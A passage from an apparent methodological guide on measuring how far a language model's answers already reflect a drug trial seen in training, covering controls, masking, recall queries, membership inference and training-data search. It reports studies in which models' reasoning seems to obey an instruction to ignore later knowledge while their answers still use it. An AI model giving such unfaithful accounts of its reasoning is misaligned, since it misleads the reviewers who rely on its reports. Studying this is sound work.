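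An invented drug avoids this problem because the model has nothing to compare the trial with. Mo and colleagues used made-up names such as "blirbex" for the same purpose, after checking that they were not in a standard dictionary or in Wikipedia's medical articles. But Du and colleagues found that models tend to change their answers less about familiar subjects, so a model may respond less to evidence about the real drug than about the invented one, even when the evidence is equally new. If responsiveness is 0.6 for the invented drug but 0.3 for the real one, the correct share is 0.52, not the calculated 0.76.

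These two errors go in opposite directions, so the reviewer can run both controls and compare them. If they give similar shares, neither error is likely to be large. If one gives 0.50 and the other 0.76, the true share may lie between them, although this isn't guaranteed. She should use several invented trials of each type, in sessions that save nothing, so that the trials can't turn up in later answers.

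Dividing by a measured response adds noise. If the real and control shifts each have a standard error of 0.10, a share of 0.76 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1. If the invented trial doesn't move the answer by more than the noise floor, the estimate is useless, because a model that ignores new trials would give the same two answers whether or not it had absorbed the real one.

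## Why the test fails when the evidence was in the training data

If a trial report was in the model's training data, the withheld answer may already reflect it, even though the reviewer deleted it from the prompt. That alone would not spoil the test, because with an ideal model the absorbed share would correctly come out as 1. But a real model may also react wrongly when it is shown the trial, and the reviewer has no answer produced without any influence from the trial to compare with.

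### Four explanations for two answers

In the smaller-trial example, the trial has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the model's other evidence has a ratio of 3. The two basic cases were a model that makes full use of a new trial and a model that recognises a trial it already learned from in training, but two more are possible. A model that was not trained on the trial may ignore it when the reviewer supplies it, and answer 75% with and without it. A model that learned from the trial in training may count it again, and change its answer from 92.3% to 98.0%.

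The last column of the table shows the reviewer's conclusion if she trusts the estimated share and adds the rest of the trial to the withheld answer. The correct conclusion is 92.3% in every row.

| Model | Withheld | Supplied | Shift | Estimated share | True share | Reviewer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never met the trial, uses it | 75% | 92.3% | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 92.3% |
| Never met the trial, ignores it | 75% | 75% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
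| Absorbed the trial, recognises it | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 92.3% |
| Absorbed the trial, counts it again | 92.3% | 98.0% | 1.386 | 0 | 1 | 98.0% |

The chance that the drug fails is actually one in 13. If the model ignores a new trial, the reviewer wrongly concludes that its report already fully reflected the trial, and she puts the chance at one in four. If the model counts a trial it was already trained on a second time, she mistakes the trial for new evidence and puts the chance at one in 49.

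A little algebra shows where the information runs out. Let *b* be the log-odds from the model's other evidence and *s* the strength of the trial. Let *a* be the fraction of the trial that the withheld answer already reflects, and *c* the fraction that the model adds when it sees the trial. Then

withheld log-odds = *b* + *a* × *s*

supplied log-odds = *b* + (*a* + *c*) × *s*

The shift is *c* × *s*, so the test estimates the absorbed share as 1 − *c*. The true share is *a*, so the estimate is correct only if *a* + *c* = 1, meaning that the supplied answer counts the trial exactly once. The reviewer has only two answers, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns (*a*, *b* and *c*).

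She can tell from the withheld answer whether the model has absorbed the trial only if she knows *b*. In the table, that answer is 75% when the trial is new and 92.3% when the model has absorbed it. But suppose she doesn't know *b*, and gets 92.3% with the trial withheld and 98.0% with it shown. The model may have counted an absorbed trial again, and the correct conclusion is 92.3%. Or the trial may be new and the model's chemical evidence may have a ratio of 12 instead of 3, and 98.0% is correct. Two answers of 75% are also ambiguous. The model may have ignored a new trial. But if its other evidence counts slightly against the drug, with a ratio of 3/4, then absorbing the trial raises its odds to 3, and 75% is the correct conclusion.

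A pharmacologist could estimate how strong the chemical evidence is, but the estimate would have to be accurate to within a factor of two to distinguish a ratio of 3 from a ratio of 12. It would also have to describe the evidence this model draws on, which may differ from what the pharmacologist knows.

The matched-control estimate detects a model that ignores new trials, but not one that counts an absorbed trial again. Such a model shifts by 1.386 for both the invented trial and the real one, so the corrected share is still zero. Reversing the trial's result doesn't help either. If a model answers 92.3% with the trial withheld and treats the reversed report as a new trial, its answer falls to 85.0% whether or not it absorbed the original.

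The same ambiguity arises when the evidence is someone's opinion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that forecasts from public platforms are probably in models' training data. A model that agrees with the human forecasters may therefore be copying them, in which case a verifier who treats the agreement as confirmation counts the human forecast twice.

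### Exposure without influence

Even if the reviewer knew that the trial was in the training data, she would not know *a*. A model can learn a fact in training without using it to answer a related question. It might correctly complete the sentence "The trial's main result was" and still give the same probability that the drug works as it would have given had it not been trained on the trial. The true share would then be zero, and she should add the whole trial.

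The idea that models often fail to connect what they learned in training dates back to work on small, early models. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reports that a model that reads "A robin is a bird" in pretraining does not become more likely to predict that robins can fly. But when a prompt introduces a made-up animal with "A wug is a bird", a fully trained model can infer that a wug can fly.

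In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021) saved copies of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, at 20 points during its pretraining. They gave each copy one more training step on a batch of text that included 20 general statements such as "A bird can fly". Then they measured how much the log-probability of related statements had changed. Like the shift, this measure subtracts the value before the evidence from the value after it, but here the evidence went into the weights instead of the prompt.

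If BERT had drawn inferences from the general statements, the correct related statements should have gained more probability than false ones, but they did not. In the second half of pretraining, a step on statements like "A bird can fly" raised BERT's probability that a robin is a fish more than its probability that a robin is a bird. One training step on a small model from 2018 is weak evidence about a trial that hundreds of documents discuss, but later work with larger models has found a similar gap.

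In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in the prompt or through *fine-tuning*, which is additional training on a small set of texts. One set of facts described fictional celebrities, with the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four. With the facts in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have given 25%. It always preferred names that had come at the end of a sentence in training.

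In another experiment, the facts formed a connected system of 110 categories, and the researchers used nonsense words for all the terms so that pretraining could not help. The fine-tuned model then did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the system pointed to the same answer. It still did worse than the model with the facts in its prompt. Adding training text that spelled out the inferences closed this gap and in many cases reversed it.

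That last result matters for medical evidence because editorials, guidelines and news reports often state what a trial implies. A model trained on sentences such as "the drug is now an established treatment for chronic pain" doesn't have to work out the conclusion from the trial's figures. The absorbed share may therefore depend more on the amount of commentary than on whether the training data included the trial report, although nobody seems to have measured this.

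Whether the model reasons in writing before it answers also matters. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to write out and combine relevant facts before answering. On conclusions that required two separate facts, it did almost as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It also improved on a second set of facts not used in the reasoning training. Reversals with no alternative route to the answer remained hard, because the model could only propose candidates and check each one against what it had learned. It did better than chance on these, but much worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

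The same model may give a withheld answer of 75% when it replies at once and 92.3% when it reasons first and recalls the trial. If the model reasoned before writing its report, a share that the reviewer measures with reasoning switched off doesn't apply to that report.

Some facts from training can also affect a model's answer only when the prompt contains something related to them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names of invented chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, but not on any of their conversations. When the prompt then contained sample replies, the model correctly named at least one of the chatbots that could have written them. In the reviewer's test, supplying a trial report might similarly lead the model to use a safety warning from training that had no effect on its answer without the report, which would distort the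 shift.

These experiments make a large shift harder to interpret. Suppose the reviewer is certain that the trial was in the training data, and the supplied query still raises the log-odds by the full 1.386. The model may have counted the trial twice. Or it may be using the trial for the first time, since facts in a prompt often have more effect than the same facts in the weights. In that case the estimated share of zero is correct.

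### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

An obvious remedy is to add an instruction to the withheld query, such as "Disregard any results you know from trials of this drug". Forecasting researchers have similarly told models to answer as if it were an earlier date, so that they can test them on past events, whose outcomes are already available.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore what they know when instructed to. They divided 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments into 201 with outcomes from before the models' training cutoffs and 276 with outcomes from after them. Nine models answered each question three times, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023, a date earlier than all the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

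The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes an outcome harder to suppress. If so, the reviewer should expect an instruction to work worst for a famous trial.

The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, hoping this would keep them to the date limit or at least reveal when they broke it. When the prompt included the date instruction, step-by-step reasoning changed the scores only slightly. GPT-4o then checked the reasoning for references to anything after the date limit and found none in more than 98% of cases. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. Yet the forecasts were still much better on the questions with older outcomes.

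Sometimes the leak was obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 100% and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. Other cases are harder to judge, such as when Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 and cited how rarely such conflicts end within a year. Someone with no knowledge of 2023 could have reasoned the same way, so the text alone doesn't show whether the model drew on the outcome.

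The three models with special training in reasoning had slightly cleaner reasoning texts than the other six, but their gaps were larger (0.097 against 0.067 when the models reasoned first). Li, Wang and colleagues propose that this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so the models learn to produce a presentable argument for an answer they already have. Their experiment didn't test that explanation, and three models are too few to show a general pattern. The result is still a reason for a reviewer not to conclude that the trial had no effect just because the reasoning in a withheld answer doesn't mention it.

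An instruction that partly works can mislead her more than no instruction. Suppose the model has absorbed the whole trial and the instruction removes half of the trial's effect, so that the model's answer falls from 92.3% to 85.7%. If she assumes that 85.7% excludes the trial and adds the trial's full 1.386 in log-odds, she gets 96.0%, when the correct answer is 92.3%. The half is only for illustration, because a 52% gap in Brier scores doesn't translate into a fraction of log-odds.

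### Were the later questions just harder?

Models would also score worse on the later questions if those questions were harder, even without a leak. Li, Wang and colleagues made three comparisons to rule this out.

The most convincing comparison gives two models the same questions, so difficulty can't explain a gap between their scores. Outcomes from the last quarter of 2024 fell before the training cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the better forecaster in general, because it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 on questions whose answers neither model could have seen.

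This comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3.2 had learned the outcomes. Its training data also included more of the news leading up to them, which would help it even if the outcomes were missing. The distinction is less important for the reviewer, because conference abstracts and company announcements from the months before a trial's publication can also overlap with the trial, and the instruction was supposed to suppress all of that.

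The second comparison follows each model's scores over time. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 around September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 around January 2025, in each case close to the model's own cutoff. If the questions had become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

The third comparison is with people. Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The small human difference of 0.011 is weak evidence that the two sets were equally difficult. The human forecasts came from the first two weeks of each question and were barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, so they could hardly have shown a difference in difficulty. The models' difference of 0.13 also seems to come from prompts without the instruction, because the gaps reported for prompts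 with it are only 0.06 to 0.10.

The questions were also divided imperfectly. One question in the later set asked about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025, but the Gemini model that answered it has a stated cutoff in January 2025. Such mistakes would make the measured gap too small. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that the sets may still differ in difficulty. Given the comparison on identical questions, this is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

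### Why nobody can check that the instruction worked

Suppose the reviewer adds the instruction and the model's answer drops from 92.3% to 75%. She would expect exactly that drop if the model had set the trial aside, but she might also see it if the model were imitating a less informed forecaster and happened to give 75%.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves that a model's outputs can't separate these explanations. Applied to the reviewer's case, the argument involves two models. One is the actual model, which was trained on all the data, including the trial. The other is the model that the same training would have produced without the trial. She wants the second model's answer, but that model doesn't exist, so every answer she can collect comes from the first. Whatever the first model answers, the second could have given the same answer, if the instruction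 worked, or a different one, if it failed. Rewording the instruction only produces more answers from the first model.

In their terms, the answer she wants is *not identified*, meaning that the available observations don't determine it. They also prove that the observations don't rule out any of the possible answers. Forecasts are uninformative whether they are right or wrong, because a correct one may reflect skill or recall, and a wrong one may be an honest error or an imitation of what people believed at the time. Retraining the model to "forget" something doesn't solve this unless somebody can examine the weights, because the retraining may only have suppressed it.

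The proof's conclusion is so strong because it assumes nothing about how the actual model and the missing one are related. A reviewer willing to make assumptions can infer more. For example, if an instruction never pushes an answer below what the missing model would have given, then an answer of 85.7% means the missing model would have answered 85.7% or less. But the reviewer would need evidence for that assumption other than the model's answers to this question.

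Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested instructions on GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. They asked it for US economic growth in each quarter and told it to use no information from after 2010. The instruction had practically no effect when it appeared only in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The model was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% for 98% of quarters after 2010, compared with 40% of the few quarters after its real cutoff.

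When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 9 of the other 13. Those 13 answers could still have drawn on the figures, because the weights hadn't changed and the other version of the prompt had shown that the model could produce them. A tester therefore can't treat the refusals as evidence that the instruction worked.

Paleka and colleagues give a smaller example of a prompt changing what a model discloses. Asked when Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, GPT-4o replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers changed the knowledge cutoff stated in the system prompt from October to November 2023, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that it could have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. Even so, if the model tells a reviewer that it hasn't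 heard of her trial, that doesn't prove the trial had no influence on its answer.

Training on later events can also change how a model reads a text it has never seen. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model with no data from after 2007 might classify its tone as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. A model that has learned that a drug became a standard treatment may likewise rate an early, mediocre trial of it as strong evidence. The reviewer can probably rely on such a model to copy the number of patients from the report, but she should not rely on it to rate the strength of the trial's evidence.

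### Hiding the names

If the model can't suppress what it learned about the drug, the reviewer may be able to keep it from recognizing which drug she means. She can try *masking*, which means replacing names, dates and other identifying details with neutral labels. For example, she would write "Drug A" instead of the real name in both queries.

Models can often identify the source of a text even after identifying details have been removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from chief executives' opening statements in calls with investors, and asked GPT-4o which company each statement came from and when. One statement referred only to things like production bottlenecks, design centres and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified it as coming from the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018.

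It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For other companies, the success rate depended on size.

| Companies | Calls | Company identified |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 196 | 100% |
| Large | 593 | 66% |
| Medium | 586 | 41% |
| Small | 466 | 31% |

Shorter texts contain fewer identifying details. From a single masked headline, the model identified companies in the largest size group 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. A trial report is more like the long statements, because its combination of condition, dose, number of patients and length of treatment may fit only one trial.

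Recognition doesn't show that the model saw the text in training. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a month of masked headlines about one company at a time, it identified 29% of the companies from headlines published after its cutoff, compared with 21% for earlier ones. General knowledge of the companies was evidently enough. Even if the model can't name the company, its answer might still draw on what it learned about the industry or the period. Asking the model to name the drug can therefore prove to the reviewer that a mask has failed, but not that it has worked.

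Masking also removes more than the trial. A model that doesn't know which drug it is judging can't use the drug's chemistry, so its withheld answer might fall from 75% to the general success rate of 50%. With the trial added, it would rise to 80%, and the reviewer would calculate an absorbed share of zero. That figure applies only to the masked answer, but the report she wants to use came from a model that knew the drug's name. She could restore the chemistry by describing the molecule in the prompt, but a more precise description would make the drug easier to recognise.

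The masked queries are still useful as a control, since they show how the model reacts to the real report when it apparently doesn't recognise the trial. If the masked shift is 1.386 and the shift with the real name is close to zero, absorption is a plausible explanation. If both shifts are 1.386, the trial may be new to the model, or the model may have absorbed it and counted it again. To tell which, the reviewer needs other evidence, starting with whether the model can recall the trial. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) similarly tries to diagnose the influence of later information on forecasts instead of removing it.

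## Checking whether the model met the evidence in training

The reviewer can check whether the trial was in the training data by prompting the model for details of the trial, looking for signs of the trial report in the model's token probabilities, or searching the data.

| Check | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall query | The model itself, ideally with token probabilities | Exposure is likely if the model gives details that it could hardly guess | Little, because the model may hold information that it can't state |
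| Membership inference | Token probabilities for the whole text, ideally also from a similar model trained without it | Exposure is somewhat more likely | Almost nothing if the text appeared only once |
| Corpus search | The full training data | The data contains the text or part of it | The data contains no exact copy, but may contain rewordings |

All three checks concern exposure, not influence on the answer.

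### The recall score

Gao, Jiang and Yan developed a recall check for financial forecasts in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. Researchers often ask a model whether an old headline was good news for a company's stock, then compare the answer with what the stock did. If the training data described the stock's movement, the model may answer correctly by recalling that movement instead of forecasting it.

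The recall query leaves out the headline. It names only a company and a date, and asks whether the stock closed higher or lower than on the previous trading day. The model must answer from memory with one word: "up", "down" or "unknown". The *recall score* is the probability that the model gives to the first two answers:

recall score = P("up") + P("down")

In July 2020, Kodak announced a US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its stock rose roughly 318% the next day. Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 when the prompt contained only the company's name, stock symbol and the date of the rise.

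This model's training data ends in December 2023. For 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the average recall score was 0.41. About 23% of the scores were at least 0.95, while in about 42% of cases nearly all the probability went to "unknown". For dates in 2024, no score reached 0.0001. This drop links the score to the training data. However, a model that answered "unknown" for recent dates would produce the same drop, so the drop doesn't prove that every high score before the cutoff reflects a real memory.

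Many of the high scores probably don't reflect correct recall, because the score measures whether the model commits to an answer, not whether the answer is right. Gao and colleagues checked whether P("up") minus P("down") predicted the next day's return. It did, but going from complete confidence in "down" to complete confidence in "up" raised the expected return by only 0.53 percentage points. A typical rise in the data was about 1.1% and a typical fall about 1.0%, so reliable recall should have produced a much larger difference. Their calculation removes movements shared by the whole market, which may hide some correct recall, but many of the confident answers must still have been guesses.

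### From recall to forecast

A model might recall an outcome and still judge the headline on its merits. To find out, Gao and colleagues estimated this regression:

return = *b*₁ × forecast + *b*₂ × recall score + *b*₃ × (forecast × recall score) + other terms

The forecast is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. If *b*₃ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where the recall score is higher, which suggests that remembered outcomes have contaminated them.

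A forecast one step higher went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. A rise of one standard deviation in the recall score added 0.067 points, about 32% of the headline forecast's average effect. In a second task, the model used transcripts of companies' calls with investors to predict their capital spending two quarters later, and the same rise in the recall score added about 12%. After the cutoff, *b*₃ was not statistically significant in either task.

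The argument behind the test divides each outcome into a part that somebody could predict from the text and a surprise. A contaminated forecast contains some of the surprise:

forecast = genuine forecast + *γ* × recall score × surprise

Here *γ* measures how strongly memorized information affects the model's output. If *γ* is zero, so is *b*₃. For a positive *b*₃ to indicate contamination, the recall score must be unrelated to both the genuine forecast and the surprise. Outcomes must also be equally unpredictable at high and low recall scores.

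The last assumption is doubtful for stocks. The average recall score peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. A good headline may also move a stock further in such a year, which could make *b*₃ positive without any recall. The comparison after the cutoff should reveal this problem, but recall scores vary so little there that *b*₃ is almost impossible to estimate. In the spending task, the tiny remaining differences between the probabilities of the two directions still predicted spending after the cutoff. The model could not have remembered those outcomes, so the differences must reflect something else, perhaps the type of company.

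The test can also miss severe contamination. If genuine forecasts and surprises have the same variance, the formula that Gao and colleagues derive gives a slope of outcomes on forecasts of 1 when none of the surprise leaks into the forecast and 1.21 when 41% of it does. When all of it leaks in, the slope is 1 again because the forecast equals the outcome. They exclude this case by assumption.

A reviewer with one trial can't run the regression, which needs many forecasts with known outcomes. She can use the recall query, but the study used it only to test whether the model remembered the outcome (the stock's movement), not the evidence (the headline). In her case, the trial is the evidence, and the outcome is whether the drug works. A model may remember the trial's figures or the drug's regulatory approval without remembering the other, so she should ask about each separately. Recall of the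 approval matters too, because regulators may have relied on the trial.

### Writing a recall query for one document

For the drug trial, the query could be:

"In the trial of [drug] for chronic pain that [first author] and colleagues published in [journal] in [month and year], did pain fall more with the drug than with the placebo? Answer only from what you recall about this trial. If you do not recall it, answer 'unknown'. Reply with one word: yes, no or unknown."

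The query has to identify the trial without revealing its result, so the tester should leave out a title such as "[Drug] relieves chronic pain". She should also turn off search and start a new session. Gao and colleagues recommend answer words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so that she can read the probabilities of all three answers at one position in the reply. If token probabilities aren't available, she can run the query many times and count the answers.

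A correct "yes" is weak evidence that the model saw the trial in training. If a model that had never been trained on the trial would guess "yes" 70% of the time, a correct answer is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely from a model that remembers it. Details that are hard to guess are much better evidence. If such an untrained model would name the exact number of patients one time in 200, a correct number is up to 200 times as likely from a model that remembers the trial. The reviewer should choose the details before she asks, because in a long reply something will usually match by chance.

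She also needs to know how readily the model claims to remember any trial. To test this, she can send the same query about an invented trial and about a real one published after the training cutoff. If the recall score is 0.82 for her trial and 0.60 for the invented one, much of the 0.82 may reflect this general readiness.

### Confident but wrong recall

Models sometimes report memories that are wrong. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket about events from 2023 and 2024. They instructed each model to list at least two concrete details if it remembered the event, and not to invent any if it didn't. A recalled outcome scored 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was right but came with clear factual errors, and 1 if everything was right.

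On the question of whether Anna Sawai won an Emmy for best actress in a drama, a model correctly recalled that she did, but gave the date of the ceremony as 22 September instead of 15 September. An error like this doesn't rule out that the model met the evidence in training. A reviewer who required every detail to be exact would miss many real but imprecise memories.

Bhaskara and colleagues then compared these memories with the models' forecasts on other questions. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions. Forecast error was higher when the model had recalled more of their outcomes wrongly. The regression coefficient was 0.20 for wrong recall and 0.07 for no recall, both relative to recall that got the outcome right but some details wrong. If the model recalled one more of the ten outcomes wrongly instead of partly correctly, the squared forecast error was about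 0.02 higher. The cause is uncertain, since sparse training data on a subject could lead to both wrong memories and poor forecasts. "Confident" is also relative, because the models gave less extreme probabilities when their recall was wrong than when it was right.

A wrong answer with a high recall score has two possible explanations. The model may have made up the result, which would make the recall score a false positive. Or it may have learned a garbled account of the trial, which would affect the answer it gives when the evidence is withheld.

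Suppose the model's other evidence gives odds of 3, but the model wrongly remembers the trial as unfavourable. The false memory has a strength of −0.754, so the model's answer with the trial report withheld is 58.5% instead of 75%. If the reviewer adds the real trial's strength of 1.386, she gets 85.0%. To reach the correct conclusion of 92.3%, she would also have to remove the effect of the false memory. If the model's answer shifts by more than the trial's strength when it sees the real report, that is a possible sign of a false memory, because an ideal model that accepts the report as a correction moves by 2.140.

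### Facts that the model can't state

A model can also fail a recall query even though its weights still carry some trace of the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B one after another on twenty invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. In one version, the training for each fact repeated a single statement. After the twentieth fact, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier ones correctly.

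The team also measured the log-probability that the model gave to a statement of each fact before training on it, just afterwards, and at the end of the sequence. Over three runs, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact at the end. In the median case, the statement still had 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training on that fact. Of the model's wrong answers to these questions, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later. The later training had apparently changed which fact the questions brought up without removing the older one.

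A reply of "unknown" is therefore poor evidence that the trial was absent from the training data. How poor is uncertain, because the experiment used a small model and invented facts that mostly contradicted what it had already learned. O'Neill and colleagues measured each fact with one statement and did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts. They also did not test whether such a trace changes the model's probability for a related claim, which is what matters for overlap.

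### Membership inference

Training on a text can affect a model's token probabilities even when the model can't state the text's content. A tester could look for this effect with *membership inference*, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a particular text was in its training data.

The simplest method gives the model the text and averages how improbable it found each token. This average is called the loss, and a low loss means that the text was familiar or easy to predict. The other common methods try to separate those two explanations:

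- Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, such as the 20% that the model found hardest, because a text from the training data should contain fewer surprises.
- The zlib method divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, to allow for text that is simple or repetitive.
- Reference methods compare the loss with that of another model, ideally one that is similar but had no access to the text.

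The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a test rates a text from the training data as more likely to be training data than a text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, show how easily a test for whether a text was in a model's training data can seem to work. They used seven models to score sentences about stock prices on particular dates, and counted a sentence as training data if its date came before the model's cutoff. Their combined score included the time between the date and the cutoff. This feature alone necessarily had an AUC of 1.000, because the same two dates determined which sentences counted as training data.

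Roy and colleagues found a less obvious problem when they kept the date fixed and asked which of the seven models had that date in training. The raw loss had an AUC of 0.99. But the newer models, which had later cutoffs, also gave lower losses to most text, so the loss mainly reflected which model had produced it. Once they put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUCs of the five methods fell to between 0.49 and 0.54. They withdrew their earlier claim that filtering by these scores improved trading results.

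Their result isn't a fair test of membership inference for documents, because nobody knows whether any of their sentences were in the training data. Better tests use OLMo 2, a model family whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched texts from that data with outside texts on vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. The best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68. For texts from pretraining, the zlib method had an AUC of only 0.59. When the two groups of texts no longer matched, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, so a difference in style or date can look like membership. *CheckMIABench* (2026) likewise found limited success on pretraining data from two open model families.

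In the most informative experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training with new documents added (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026). They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The published model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, gave them a better reference than any ordinary tester has.

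Even so, a single exposure was hard to detect. The AUC was 0.767, but a test's practical value depends on the share of inserted documents it catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others. The table gives this rate for documents inserted once and shows how a result would change the opinion of a reviewer who initially thought exposure was 50% likely.

| Method | Inserted documents caught | Probability of exposure after a positive result | After a negative result |
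|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison with the reference | 3.8% | 79% | 49% |
| Comparison standardised token by token | 8.8% | 90% | 48% |
| Simple comparison, separate threshold for each type of source | 16.5% | 94% | 46% |
| Standardised comparison, separate threshold for each type of source | 31.4% | 97% | 41% |

A positive result can be useful but is rare, and a negative result does almost nothing to show that the model did not see the evidence in training. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

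Repetition makes detection easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted a document several times, the simple effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the tests began to catch most documents between four and eight exposures. A famous trial's abstract may therefore be detectable if many sites copied it word for word. Detection is also easier after fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a test that caught 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, again with 1% false positives. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own documents would therefore have a better chance of detecting them than of detecting an abstract from pretraining.

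False positives are hard to avoid because training on some scientific papers also makes others more probable. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, papers that the team never inserted gained an average of 0.042 in log-probability per token. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their matched partners. A reviewer who compared her abstract's probability in two models could therefore mistake training on similar abstracts for training on hers.

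A membership test also checks only for a particular text, but she needs to know whether the model met the evidence in any form. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text from outside the training data may closely resemble one inside it, and that a reworded training text may no longer match the original. If the model learned the trial's result from a press release and never saw the abstract, a correct test of the abstract comes out negative even though the overlap exists.

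### Searching the training data

When a developer publishes the training data, the reviewer can search it for the trial herself. Ordinary text search would be too slow for trillions of tokens, so tools such as infini-gram use a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it. The sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so finding them is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

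*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of index to trace a model's output back to its training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the program splits the output into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest passage that also occurs in the data. It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included the phrase with her date of birth.

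Tracing the model's output won't help the reviewer much if the output is only "67%", because that figure appears in many documents unrelated to the drug. She should search for the trial instead, starting with its registration number, its title and the sentence that states its main result. A match for the title alone may come from a reference list that doesn't mention the result, so she has to read the passages she finds.

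She can also measure how much of the abstract is in the data. Shi and colleagues calculated the fraction of a text's 13-token sequences that also occurred in OLMo 2's training data, and treated the text as absent only if that fraction was below 20%. An abstract of 250 tokens has 238 such sequences. If 200 of them match, the data almost certainly contains the abstract or large parts of it. If 10 match, they are probably stock phrases, such as the description of a standard statistical test.

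A search that finds nothing rules out only exact copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace was usually much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Similarly, a search for "response rate 66.7%" would miss a news story that says "two out of three patients felt better". The reviewer should therefore also search for the drug's name near words such as "trial", "pain" and "placebo", and read the results.

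The main limitation is access to the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have complete public data for every stage of training. For a commercial model, the reviewer can search a public collection of web pages as a rough substitute. If hundreds of those pages report the trial's result and predate the model's cutoff, its training data probably contained some of them. Finding none is less informative, because the developer may have used journals, books or licensed news that the collection lacks.

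## Comparisons with models that never saw the evidence

Suppose the reviewer could ask two models about the drug. They have the same design and the same training data, except that one set of data includes the trial and the other doesn't. Without the trial in the prompt, the first model answers 92.3% and the second answers 75%. Training on the trial has therefore raised the log-odds by 2.485 − 1.099 = 1.386. This difference is the *training effect*:

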